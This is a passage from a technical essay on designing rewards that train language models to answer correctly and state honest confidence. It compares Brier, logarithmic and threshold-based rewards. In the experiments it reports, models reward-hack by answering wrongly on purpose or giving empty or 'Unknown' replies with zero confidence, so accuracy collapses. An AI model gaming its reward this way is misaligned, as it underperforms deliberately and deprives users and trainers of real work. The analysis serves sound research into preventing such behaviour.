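
### What carries over to a trained model

A programmer can introduce something very similar to a dislike of risk into training by transforming the rewards. If the program uses the Brier-based score 1 − (q − a)² as a numerical reward and then takes its square root, the best report for p = 0.7 falls to 0.653, as it did for the forecaster.

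Capping rewards can do more damage. Suppose the program cuts every score above 0.8 down to 0.8. A right answer reaches the cap at a reported confidence of about 0.553, and reporting more only lowers the score when the answer is wrong. The best report is therefore about 0.553 whether p is 0.6 or 0.99.

A randomized binary reward is immune to both problems. For any fixed transformation f,

E[f(R)] = f(0) + P(R = 1) · [f(1) − f(0)]

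which is the two-prize argument with f in place of u. As long as f(1) is larger than f(0), the report with the highest chance of a 1 is still the best. A cap of 0.8, for instance, merely turns rewards of 0 and 1 into 0 and 0.8.

The program has to apply f to each reward separately, after the draw. If it first averages several draws for the same answer, the result can fall between 0 and 1, and the shape of f matters again. The formula also doesn't cover transformations that depend on the other answers in the group, because those transformations aren't fixed.

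The confusion that Danz and colleagues found is less of a concern when training a model. The model doesn't have to read a table of odds and combine them correctly, because the algorithm adjusts it according to the rewards it receives. Those updates favor the report with the highest average reward, with no added preference for a guaranteed 75% chance of reward. A prompt that explained the reward rule might still bring out human habits the model learned from text. I know of no reason to take that risk, since the training works without the explanation.

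Weak incentives near the honest report do carry over, because they come from the score itself, and a small pressure from elsewhere can outweigh them. Suppose another part of the reward favors confident wording, and its average value rises steadily by c as the stated confidence goes from 0 to 1. The model then does best by maximizing −(q − p)² + cq, which gives

q = p + c/2

With c = 0.1, the best report is 5 points too high on every question, except where that would exceed the top of the scale.

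The problem gets worse if the model has to spread its confidence over many possible answers instead of giving one number. De Haan (2020) proves in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space* that the quadratic rule's incentives shrink toward zero as the number of possible outcomes grows.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking people for less precision, such as a choice among a few ranges of probability. This could help a model too. If it reports whole percentages and p is 0.70, it loses only one reward in 10,000 by choosing the next value up. If it reports tenths, it loses one in 100. The benefit disappears when p is halfway between two allowed values, but then both are equally close to the truth.

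## Paying for correct answers and honest confidence together

If a reward scores only confidence, the model can win every time by answering wrong on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. Under the Brier-based draw, an honest attempt at a question with p = 0.7 wins only 79% of the time.

The loophole exists for every question the model isn't sure about. An honest attempt passes with probability 1 − p(1 − p), which is below 1 whenever p is between 0 and 1 and falls to 75% at p = 0.5. A wrong answer is also easy to produce, since an empty reply counts as wrong.

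In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model learned to exploit this loophole. It had already gone through ordinary pass/fail training, and they trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. Accuracy fell to zero, and the model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. In a second run, they applied the training loss only to the text in which the model analyzes and states its confidence, and accuracy held at 62%. This avoids the loophole but doesn't train the answers. Improving both the answers and the confidence at once requires rewarding correct answers too.

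### Adding a bonus for being right

The combined reward that Damani and colleagues propose, as part of a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is simply the check minus the Brier score:

R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². At full confidence that means 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At zero confidence both earn 0. The average over right and wrong answers is

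E[R] = p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the best report is q = p. A model that reports honestly earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 now earns 0, which is less than the average reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

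The curve p² is very flat near zero, though. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward under ordinary pass/fail training, but only 0.0075 under the combined reward. Going from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875 under the combined reward, compared with 0.05 under pass/fail. The combined reward never gives a worse answer a higher average, but it rises very little with progress on the hardest questions.

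### The pass/fail version

The combined reward runs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability, and the trainer can then draw a 0 or a 1 with these chances:

- a right answer wins with chance (1 + 2q − q²)/2
- a wrong answer wins with chance (1 − q²)/2

The overall chance of a 1 is [1 + p² − (q − p)²]/2, so an honest model wins with chance (1 + p²)/2. For p = 0.7:

| What the model does | Chance of a 1 if right | Chance of a 1 if wrong | Overall chance |
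|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, states 0.5 | 87.5% | 37.5% | 72.5% |
| Tries, states 0.7 | 95.5% | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| Tries, states 0.9 | 99.5% | 9.5% | 72.5% |
| Tries, states 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Answers wrong on purpose, states 0 | – | 50% | 50% |

The honest attempt is 24.5 percentage points more likely to pass than the deliberately wrong answer. However, the combined reward gives a weaker incentive for accurate confidence. Misstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the chance of passing by two percentage points, compared with four when the reward scored confidence alone.

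There is an easy way to program this. The chance of a 1 is the average of two things the trainer already has:

½ · a + ½ · [1 − (q − a)²]

So the program can flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, the reward is the result of the check, and if it lands tails, the reward comes from the Brier-based draw. The program has to hide the coin flip, like the random number U, until the model has answered. If tails were revealed earlier, the model could go back to answering wrong on purpose.

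The program also needs a rule for replies with no readable confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a sensible one, which is to fill in the worst possible confidence (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one). In the pass/fail version, a reply that leaves out its confidence would then win with chance p/2, which is always lower than its chance with an honest report.

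### How much the confidence score can count

The coin doesn't have to be fair. Suppose it selects the confidence draw with probability w and the plain check otherwise. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 wins with chance w. An honest attempt wins with chance (1 − w)p + w[1 − p(1 − p)]. For an easy and a hard question, that gives:

| Chance w of the confidence draw | Honest, p = 0.7 | Honest, p = 0.3 | Wrong on purpose |
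|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.3% | 42.3% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 74.5% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 76.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 100% |

At w = 2/3 it still pays to try on the easy question, but on the hard one the model does better by giving up. The difference between an honest attempt and a deliberately wrong answer is

p · (1 − 2w + wp)

When p is very small, the last term is negligible, so the difference is positive on every question only if w is at most 1/2, meaning that the confidence score counts no more than correctness. Misstating confidence lowers the expected reward by w(q − p)², so the fair coin (w = 1/2) gives the strongest incentive for honest confidence that this mixture can offer without reopening the loophole.

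### Why the logarithmic score fails

Damani and colleagues prove a more general condition. Take any proper score S, written as a penalty, and a bonus λ for a right answer, so that the reward is λa − S(q, a). An honest model earns on average

W(p) = λp − p · S(p, 1) − (1 − p) · S(p, 0)

If p rises slightly, the honest report rises with it, but that shift has no first-order effect on the average penalty, because the honest report already minimizes it. What remains is

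W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

A better answer is therefore never worth less than a worse one as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most λ for every p. When the stated confidence is low, a right answer brings a larger penalty than a wrong one, and the bonus has to cover the difference however low the confidence is.

For the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

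With a bonus of 1, the logarithmic score favors deliberately wrong answers even on moderately hard questions. An honest model with p = 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns 0. Trying to answer correctly earns more only when p is above about 0.648.

Damani and colleagues used a small task to test whether a model would learn to follow this incentive. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the logarithmic score soon gave that answer on nearly every question, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

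No such collapse occurred on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several short texts. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the HotpotQA test questions came with all the evidence needed to answer them. Two-thirds of the training questions lacked some of that evidence, and giving up earns the most reward on those questions.

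Clipping the confidence to [ε, 1 − ε] makes the logarithmic score usable, because it limits the extra penalty. With ε = 0.001, a bonus of log(999) ≈ 6.9 for correct answers is enough to offset that penalty. Rewards then range from about −6.9 to 6.9, and rescaling them to probabilities shrinks the differences between them. When the true probability of being correct is 0.7, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5 raises the chance of a pass by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with two points for the Brier version.

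### The general rule

Both results so far add a fixed bonus to a score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also covers rewards whose bonus changes with the stated confidence. Write f(q) for the reward for a right answer and g(q) for the reward for a wrong one, both smooth functions of q. The paper's main theorem, with a sign changed for readability, is that a reward supports both honest confidence and best effort exactly when:

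1. There is a function v(q), never negative, with f′(q) = (1 − q) · v(q) and g′(q) = −q · v(q).
2. At zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

To see what the first condition does, suppose the model raises its stated confidence slightly. Its average reward changes at the rate

p(1 − q) · v(q) − (1 − p)q · v(q) = (p − q) · v(q)

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is p. If v(q) is zero somewhere, other reports may tie with p. The ordinary pass/fail reward has v(q) = 0 everywhere, so it meets both conditions but provides no training signal for confidence. The combined Brier reward has v(q) = 2.

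The second condition closes the loophole. An honest model's average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Under the first condition, f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so if this gap isn't negative at zero confidence, it is never negative. For the reward a − k(q − a)², a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1, which is again the fair-coin limit.

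The paper also describes a model that cheats by trying its best on only some attempts, writing gibberish on the others, and honestly stating the lower success rate that results. This strategy can never beat both full effort and giving up entirely. The gap f(p) − g(p) never shrinks as p rises, so the honest reward curves upward, and the highest point on any stretch of such a curve is at one of its ends.

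The paper also proves that multiplying f and g by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to both, preserves these properties, which is why the pass/fail version works. Lowering only the reward for right answers can break them. If a trainer subtracts D from it in the combined Brier reward, an honest attempt earns p² − Dp on average, so giving up is better whenever p is below D.

Some trainers may want the model to decline to answer when it has little idea. The paper offers a construction with an adjustable threshold t for this purpose, but in the Brier case the model does better by trying only when its chance of being correct, p, is above 2t rather than t. This is because an honest attempt earns (p − t)², while a wrong answer at zero confidence earns t². For a model that gives up below 30%, t should therefore be 0.15.

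### Models that gave up

The same paper tested a range of rewards in training. The researchers mainly used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it separately on four datasets: HotpotQA, a modified HotpotQA, and the math collections BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They also trained Qwen3-4B on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one. They gave all the rewards directly as numbers, so the experiments tested the incentives but not the random draw.

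When the Brier or logarithmic score was the only reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was at most 0.03% at every difficulty level on every dataset. Its calibration error was about 0.005, almost entirely because the program counted a stated confidence of 0 as 0.005.

The modified HotpotQA shows what happens when there is a bonus for right answers but it is too small. Each question came with ten texts, two of them relevant, and the researchers removed two at random. Questions that kept both relevant texts counted as easy, those that kept one as medium, and those that kept neither as hard. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was:

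| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 53% on hard ones when the weight on the Brier score was doubled. Qwen3-4B lost fewer, 2% and 27%, but its losses were even more concentrated on hard questions. This fits the theory well, since with a double weight giving up raises the expected reward only when p is below one half. Late in training, Qwen2.5-3B sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

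Calibration measures alone would have hidden the problem. On this dataset, the model trained with the logarithmic score had a calibration error of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.04. The model trained with the properly balanced reward looks worse on both measures, at 0.06 and 0.20, but it answered more than four times as many questions correctly. The paper's overall measure, accuracy minus the Brier score, ranks the two correctly, with 0.21 for the balanced reward and 0.05 for the logarithmic score.

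However, a model doesn't always give up when the reward gives it an incentive to. With the double Brier weight, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on DeepMath-103K fell from 42% to almost zero, but on BigMath it stayed at 67%. The model kept trying even on the hardest third of BigMath, where it was right only 32% of the time. Its accuracy at the start of training may be part of the reason. With a double weight, an honest attempt earns 2p² − p, which falls until p reaches one quarter and then rises. Because training moves in small steps, a model that starts below one quarter could move toward giving up, while one that starts above it could become more accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 16% of DeepMath-103K and 25% of BigMath right. But it got only 8% of BigMath's hardest third right, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

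The logarithmic score also did no visible harm once the researchers cut its weight to 1/log(202), about 0.19, which closes the loophole for every confidence value their program allowed. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

Rewards that meet both conditions mostly preserved accuracy too. The clear exception was the paper's Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-3B reached 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K with the hybrid, compared with 42% when trained on correctness alone. A plausible cause is that the hybrid gives little reward for progress on hard questions. At p = 0.2, a small improvement raises the expected reward 0.4 times as much under the combined Brier reward as under pass/fail training, and only 0.22 times as much under the hybrid. Qwen3-4B shows a milder version of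 this pattern on the hard HotpotQA questions, with accuracy of 21.3% for correctness alone, 18.9% for the combined Brier reward, and 18.1% for the hybrid. Accuracy falls in the same order as the reward for improvement, though differences this small could be noise.

### Choosing which mistakes cost more

Among rewards that meet both conditions, the trainer can still choose which errors to penalize more. The Brier score penalizes overstating and understating confidence by 0.2 equally. Under the hybrid, with p = 0.7, overstating by 0.2 lowers expected reward by 0.130, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.047. Reporting p is still best, but a model that can't estimate p precisely has reason to report a lower confidence.

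The paper arranges such rewards on a spectrum. At one end is the reward for correctness alone, which doesn't penalize overconfidence. Next is the Overconfidence-k family, which penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence and gets closer to correctness alone as k grows. The combined Brier reward is in the middle. Beyond it is the Underconfidence-k family, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence and approaches the hybrid as k grows.

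The table shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after training, in percentage points:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B, BigMath | Qwen2.5-3B, modified HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 55 | 38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Combined Brier | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
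| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | 6 | 16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 5 | 18 |

The paper presents these results as broad support for the spectrum. The top of the table does support it, since weak penalties for overconfidence left the models there very overconfident. From the combined Brier reward down, the order is much less clear, and Qwen3-4B was slightly more overconfident under the hybrid than under the Brier reward. Choosing a score for its place on the spectrum therefore may not produce a cautious model.

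The hybrid has a further drawback as a pass/fail reward, because its penalty for a confident wrong answer is unlimited. On the confidence scale used in these experiments, which stops just short of full confidence, its rewards run from about −4.3 to 1. Rescaling them to probabilities leaves an honest attempt at p = 0.7 ahead of a deliberately wrong answer by 6.4 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the lead under the combined Brier reward.

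## Different rewards with the same expected value

The pass/fail version of the combined Brier reward uses a fair coin and a random number. Another procedure gives exactly the same chances of passing and is easier to explain to someone who doesn't know the Brier score. The program draws a confidence threshold at random, and the model's answer counts only if its stated confidence reaches the threshold. Whether a trainer can swap one version for another depends on which features of a reward affect training.

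### Only the average matters

Suppose two rewards have the same average for every combination of question x, text y and check result a. Call that average m(x, y, a). For either reward, the expected policy gradient update is

E[(R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[m(x, y, a) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The baseline b drops out as before. For a given question, text and check result, ∇ log π(y | x) is fixed, so we can first average R over its random draws. This average is m, which is the same for both rewards, so their expected updates are identical.

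The average rewards have to match for every text, not just overall. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, a program could give a reward of 1 with 70% probability, whatever the answer. This reward would have the same overall average as the pass/fail reward, but the model would learn nothing from it.

Two training runs with equal expected updates still end up with somewhat different parameters, because each run draws its own random numbers and takes slightly different steps.

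The result holds only if the update is proportional to the reward, which isn't true of some algorithms. PPO, a widely used one, often makes several updates from the same batch of texts. Once a text has become, say, 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, PPO stops raising its probability but still lowers it if the reward is below the baseline. Suppose such a text has a direct score slightly above the baseline. Using that score as the reward causes no further change, but a random reward of 0 or 1 with the same average sometimes falls below the baseline, and PPO then lowers the text's probability.

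### Changes that keep the best report

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant only changes the size of the training steps. Adding a term that depends only on the question leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline does. Together, these two changes turn the combined Brier reward, which runs from −1 to 1, into a probability.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number that varies between questions also keeps q = p as the best report on each question. But it changes how much each question counts, which matters because all questions share the same parameters.

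In some large training systems, adding a constant to every reward can change the average update. These systems write texts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. To correct for this, the trainer weights each text by the ratio of the two probabilities. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that trainers usually limit these ratios, which makes the average update depend on the constant.

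An exaggerated example shows why. A model can write only A or B. The updating program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the writing program produces A only 20% of the time. The correct weights are 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B. Measured on the log-odds of A, ∇ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a constant reward of 1 has an average effect of

0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0

If the trainer caps the weights at 2, the first term falls to 0.2 and the total becomes −0.05. Adding 1 to every reward now makes A less likely for no good reason. Subtracting the group's mean reward prevents this, because any constant shared by the whole group cancels before the weights apply. (Han and Hu show that another bias can remain when the trainer limits a separate ratio for each token.)

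*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies additions to the reward in tasks with many steps. For example, a designer might give a robot a bonus for each step toward a goal. If there is no penalty for stepping back, the robot can keep collecting bonuses by going in circles. The safe method assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step, so the additions around a circle sum to zero. The paper proves that such additions never change which behavior is best, and that any other addition could, unless the designer knows more about the task.

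For a language model, each token is a step, and the changes in potential add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. The theorem requires every finished text to have zero potential here, so the total depends only on the question. Over a whole answer, this kind of shaping is therefore equivalent to the question-only term.

A calibration term isn't shaping in this sense, because the trainer wants it to change what is optimal. Under the pass/fail reward, a model that gives its best answer is optimal whatever confidence it states. Subtracting (q − a)² makes q = p the only optimal report, and Damani and colleagues proved that giving the best answer remains optimal. The guarantee from Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this change, so a calibration reward needs its own proof that it won't favor worse answers.

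### Drawing a threshold

In the threshold version, the model first writes its answer and its confidence q. The program then draws a threshold t, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If q is at least t, the reward is the result of the check. If q is below t, the program ignores the answer and gives a reward of 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise.

The confidence reaches the threshold with probability q, which contributes qa to the average reward. The thresholds above q contribute the integral of t from q to 1, which is (1 − q²)/2. The average is therefore

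E[R | q, a] = qa + (1 − q²)/2

The combined Brier reward is a − (q − a)², which simplifies to 2qa − q² because a² = a when a is 0 or 1. Adding 1 and halving gives (1 + 2qa − q²)/2, the same expression. Both rewards are always 0 or 1 and have the same chance of being 1, so no one could tell from the rewards which procedure the program used.

The threshold version makes it easier to see why honesty maximizes the expected reward. An answer with p = 0.7 is a better bet than a coin that wins 60% of the time and a worse bet than one that wins 80%. Stating a confidence of 0.7 selects the better bet at every threshold. The threshold falls below 0.7 in 70% of draws, and the answer then wins 70% of the time. The other 30% of draws use coins that win 85% of the time on average. The overall chance of winning is 0.49 + 0.255 = 74.5%.

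If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 matters only when the threshold falls between those two values, which happens in 20% of draws. In those draws, the reward depends on the answer, which wins 70% of the time, instead of a coin that would win 80% of the time on average. Overstating confidence therefore lowers the overall chance of winning by 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points.

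Karni published this threshold mechanism for eliciting beliefs, and here the event is "the answer passes the check". A person who can't influence the event has the same best report under this mechanism as under the binarized scoring rule. A model can influence the event through its answer, so the two rules give it different incentives. The threshold mechanism's chance of a reward of 1 is half the binarized rule's chance plus a/2. The added a/2 rewards being right, which removes the incentive to answer wrong on purpose.

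The threshold t, like U, must be hidden until the model has stated its confidence. If the model knew t, it would only need to state any number above or below it. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the threshold in the prompt, so that the model decides whether to answer instead of stating a number.

### Other distributions of thresholds

The thresholds don't have to be uniformly distributed. Let the density w(t) describe how often the program draws thresholds near t. If the model raises its confidence from q by a small amount d, it reaches the threshold in about w(q)d more of the draws. In those draws, the check determines the reward instead of a coin that passes with probability q. The expected reward therefore rises by about (1 − q)w(q)d for a right answer and falls by about q · w(q)d for a wrong one.

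These are the rates that a reward needs to support both honesty and effort, with w(q) in place of v(q) from the general rule. At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both get the coin, so the loophole stays closed too. Any density that is positive everywhere therefore makes q = p the only best report and never favors a worse answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also proves the converse for smooth rewards with three properties: higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one, no report beats q = p on average, and an honest model never earns less for a better answer. Every such reward is a weighted mixture of threshold rules plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong, where the first is at least as large as the second.

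In the threshold version, raising the constant for right answers is the same as drawing a threshold of 0 more often, because that threshold always leads to the plain check. Using a threshold of 0 with probability 1 − 2w and a uniform threshold otherwise gives the same chance of passing as using the Brier-based confidence draw with probability w and the plain check otherwise. At w = 1/2, the program always draws a uniform threshold. Any larger w would require a negative probability of drawing 0, which also shows why the confidence score can't count for more than half.

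An honest model's average reward is the average of the larger of p and t. It rises with p at a rate equal to the share of thresholds at or below p, which is why the combined Brier reward rises so slowly on hard questions. At p = 0.05, only 5% of uniform thresholds lie below p, so a small increase in p raises the average reward by 5% as much as it would under the pass/fail reward. If half of the thresholds are 0 and the rest are uniform, it raises the average reward by 52.5% as much, but the incentive for honest confidence is half as strong.

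### From thresholds to familiar scores

We can also measure how much expected reward a report q loses at each threshold t compared with the better choice in hindsight. If the answer is right but q is below t, the model gets a coin flip with expected reward t instead of a certain 1, so it loses 1 − t. If the answer is wrong but q is at least t, it gets 0 instead of the coin flip, so it loses t. Otherwise it loses nothing.

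Averaged over uniform thresholds, the loss is (1 − q)²/2 for a right answer and q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives the logarithmic score. The loss for a right answer is then the integral of 1/t from q to 1, which is −log q, and the loss for a wrong answer is the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to q, which is −log(1 − q).

Schervish showed in 1989 that this works for proper scores in general. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of these threshold losses, under technical conditions that don't matter in practice (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the score is strictly proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this decomposition to breaking a signal into simple waves.

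The logarithmic weights add up to infinity, so Wu and colleagues cut them off at ε and 1 − ε to get a distribution. A program can draw a threshold t from it by choosing z uniformly between −L and L, where L = log((1 − ε)/ε), and setting t = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With ε = 0.001, about 68% of the thresholds are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under the uniform distribution. The expected reward is the clipped logarithmic reward with a bonus of L for right answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. L is the bonus that closes the loophole, and the procedure produces it without any tuning.

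Choosing a score therefore means choosing where on the confidence scale mistakes should matter. The table shows how much an honest report raises the chance of a 1, in percentage points:

| Thresholds | Stating 0.7 instead of 0.5, p = 0.7 | Stating 0.999 instead of 0.99, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Uniform | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.049 |

A single threshold gives a strong incentive at one point and none elsewhere. With the threshold always at 0.6, a model with p = 0.7 does equally well by stating 0.61, 0.7 or 1, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

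Sometimes a single threshold is still the best choice. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) consider a forecaster who can choose whether to work on improving a forecast. They look for the proper score, within fixed limits, that rewards this work most. For a single quantity, this score has one threshold, placed at what the forecaster would predict without working.

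For example, suppose an answer seems to have a 50% chance of being right, and further checking would change that to 40% or 60% with equal probability. Under uniform thresholds, an honest model's chance of a reward is (1 + p²)/2, so checking raises it from 62.5% to 63% on average. With the threshold always at 0.5, checking raises it from 50% to 55%, a gain ten times as large. To get this larger gain, the trainer must know where to put the threshold, which varies by question. Li and colleagues show that when the designer doesn't know the starting forecast, the quadratic score is within a constant factor of the best possible.

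A threshold rule also needs to know only whether the confidence is at least t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate language models whose providers hide the probabilities. Some providers let users add a bonus to one possible output. If the model has to choose between two labels, the right bonus makes it choose the first label exactly when that label's hidden probability is at least t. One such query per question, with t drawn at random, gives an estimate that is correct on average for the Brier or logarithmic score. A trainer could likewise use the threshold reward on a model that answers only "above" or "below", provided the model doesn't learn t until it has settled on its answer and its confidence.

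### Points for abstaining

The threshold reward is closely related to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend for evaluations, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts a stated penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t.

Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the threshold reward with the number t in place of a coin flip with expected value t, so for any single threshold, the same choices are best under both rules. Wu and colleagues use a version that runs from −1 to 1, with 2t − 1 for abstaining, and average it over uniform thresholds to get 2qa − q², the combined Brier reward.

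The rescaling matters when the threshold varies, because the factor 1 − t varies with it. Without rescaling, a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.99 costs 99 points, so the highest thresholds have an outsized effect on the average. Averaging the original rule over uniform thresholds gives:

- for a right answer, q
- for a wrong answer, q + log(1 − q)

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that this is the Brier-log hybrid. Two trainers could therefore both say they average the abstention rule over uniform thresholds and still use different rewards, one that limits the penalty for overconfidence and one that does not.

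To get the combined Brier reward from the original rule, a trainer has to draw low thresholds more often, with density 2(1 − t). A right answer then earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one −q². The trainer can get this density by drawing two uniform numbers and using the smaller one as the threshold.

### Correctness minus probability

The rewards so far apply to a confidence that the model writes as text. Some models instead give a probability to each option on a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". These models allow a third way to get a Brier score. The program samples one option according to the model's probabilities. It scores the option 1 if correct and 0 if not, then subtracts the probability the model gave that option to get the reward.

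Write q_k for the model's probability for option k, and a_k for 1 if that option is right and 0 if it isn't. The reward for sampling option k is a_k − q_k. Since q_k · ∇ log q_k = ∇q_k, the expected update is

Σ q_k (a_k − q_k) ∇ log q_k = Σ (a_k − q_k) ∇q_k

= −½ ∇ Σ (q_k − a_k)²

The sum in the last line is the Brier score over all options, so the average update lowers that score at half the usual rate. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and credits the method to eve-rlcd, an open-source project by Anthony Maio.

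For example, a model might give "spam" a probability of 0.9 for messages that are spam 70% of the time. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 when the program samples "spam" and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when it samples "not spam". Training therefore lowers the probability of "spam" until it reaches 0.7, where both average rewards are zero and training no longer changes the probability on average.

The average of this reward is a poor guide to training progress, and the Brier score on labeled examples is a better one. An honest model gets an average reward of exactly 0, while a model that gave "spam" a probability of 0.6 would get 0.02. Training still settles on 0.7 because the update treats each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains the model's own probability and so changes as the model changes. If the program also differentiated through the reward, training would move toward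 0.6 instead.

The rewards run from −1 to 1, so the rescaling to 0 or 1 works here too. The program can give a reward of 1 with probability (1 + a_k − q_k)/2, and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, it can flip a fair coin and give the result of the check on heads, or a 1 with probability 1 − q_k and a 0 otherwise on tails. The added constant has no effect on the average update, but the halving makes it a quarter of the Brier gradient.

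Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tried the unrescaled reward on a model that chooses among listed options. After 200 steps of ordinary supervised training, they sampled 32 options for each decision and subtracted the group's mean reward, which only multiplies the expected update by 31/32. On 10,027 test decisions, the model reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for a version that continued with supervised training. Its calibration error was 0.076 against 0.093, and was lower in all three pairs of runs. But on questions that lacked the information needed to answer, it gave a confident answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 17.5%. The supervised version trained on the logarithmic score as well as the Brier score, so the sampling may not have caused these differences.

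Sampling has no advantage when the trainer knows the right option for every question, because the program can then compute the Brier score and its gradient directly. Antunes and colleagues do this, since it leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. They see a use for the sampled reward when the trainer learns only whether the chosen option was right. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong department finds out that the choice was wrong but may not find out which department was right.

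## What the random draw costs in variance

Two rewards with the same average can differ in how much they vary around it, and a noisier reward needs more answers to teach the same thing. Once the model has written a text and the check has returned its result, the direct score S is a fixed number. The randomized reward R is then 1 with probability S, which gives it a variance of S(1 − S). Averaged over texts and check results, the total is

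Var(R) = Var(S) + E[S(1 − S)]

Var(S) is there with or without the draw, and E[S(1 − S)] is what the draw adds.

Under the Brier-based score S = 1 − (q − a)², a model that honestly states q = 0.8 when p = 0.8 scores 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, so Var(S) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576. The random draw adds 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.0768, for a total variance of 0.1344.

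The draw therefore more than doubles the variance. But the ordinary pass/fail reward that RLVR already uses has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the same question, so the randomized reward is no noisier. However, the signal about confidence is much weaker than the signal about correctness.

The noise carries over to the policy gradient. With a fixed baseline b, one text contributes (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) to the update, and the draw adds

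E[ S(1 − S) · ‖∇ log π(y | x)‖² ]

to its variance, where ‖·‖² is the squared length of the vector. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, derive the same term for a different source of noise, an AI judge whose yes-or-no verdicts are partly random. The vector covers the whole text, so an unlucky draw makes the reasoning and the answer less likely along with the confidence. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 gets a 0 in 4% of draws, and training then pushes down a correct solution for no good reason.

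### Telling 0.8 from 0.9

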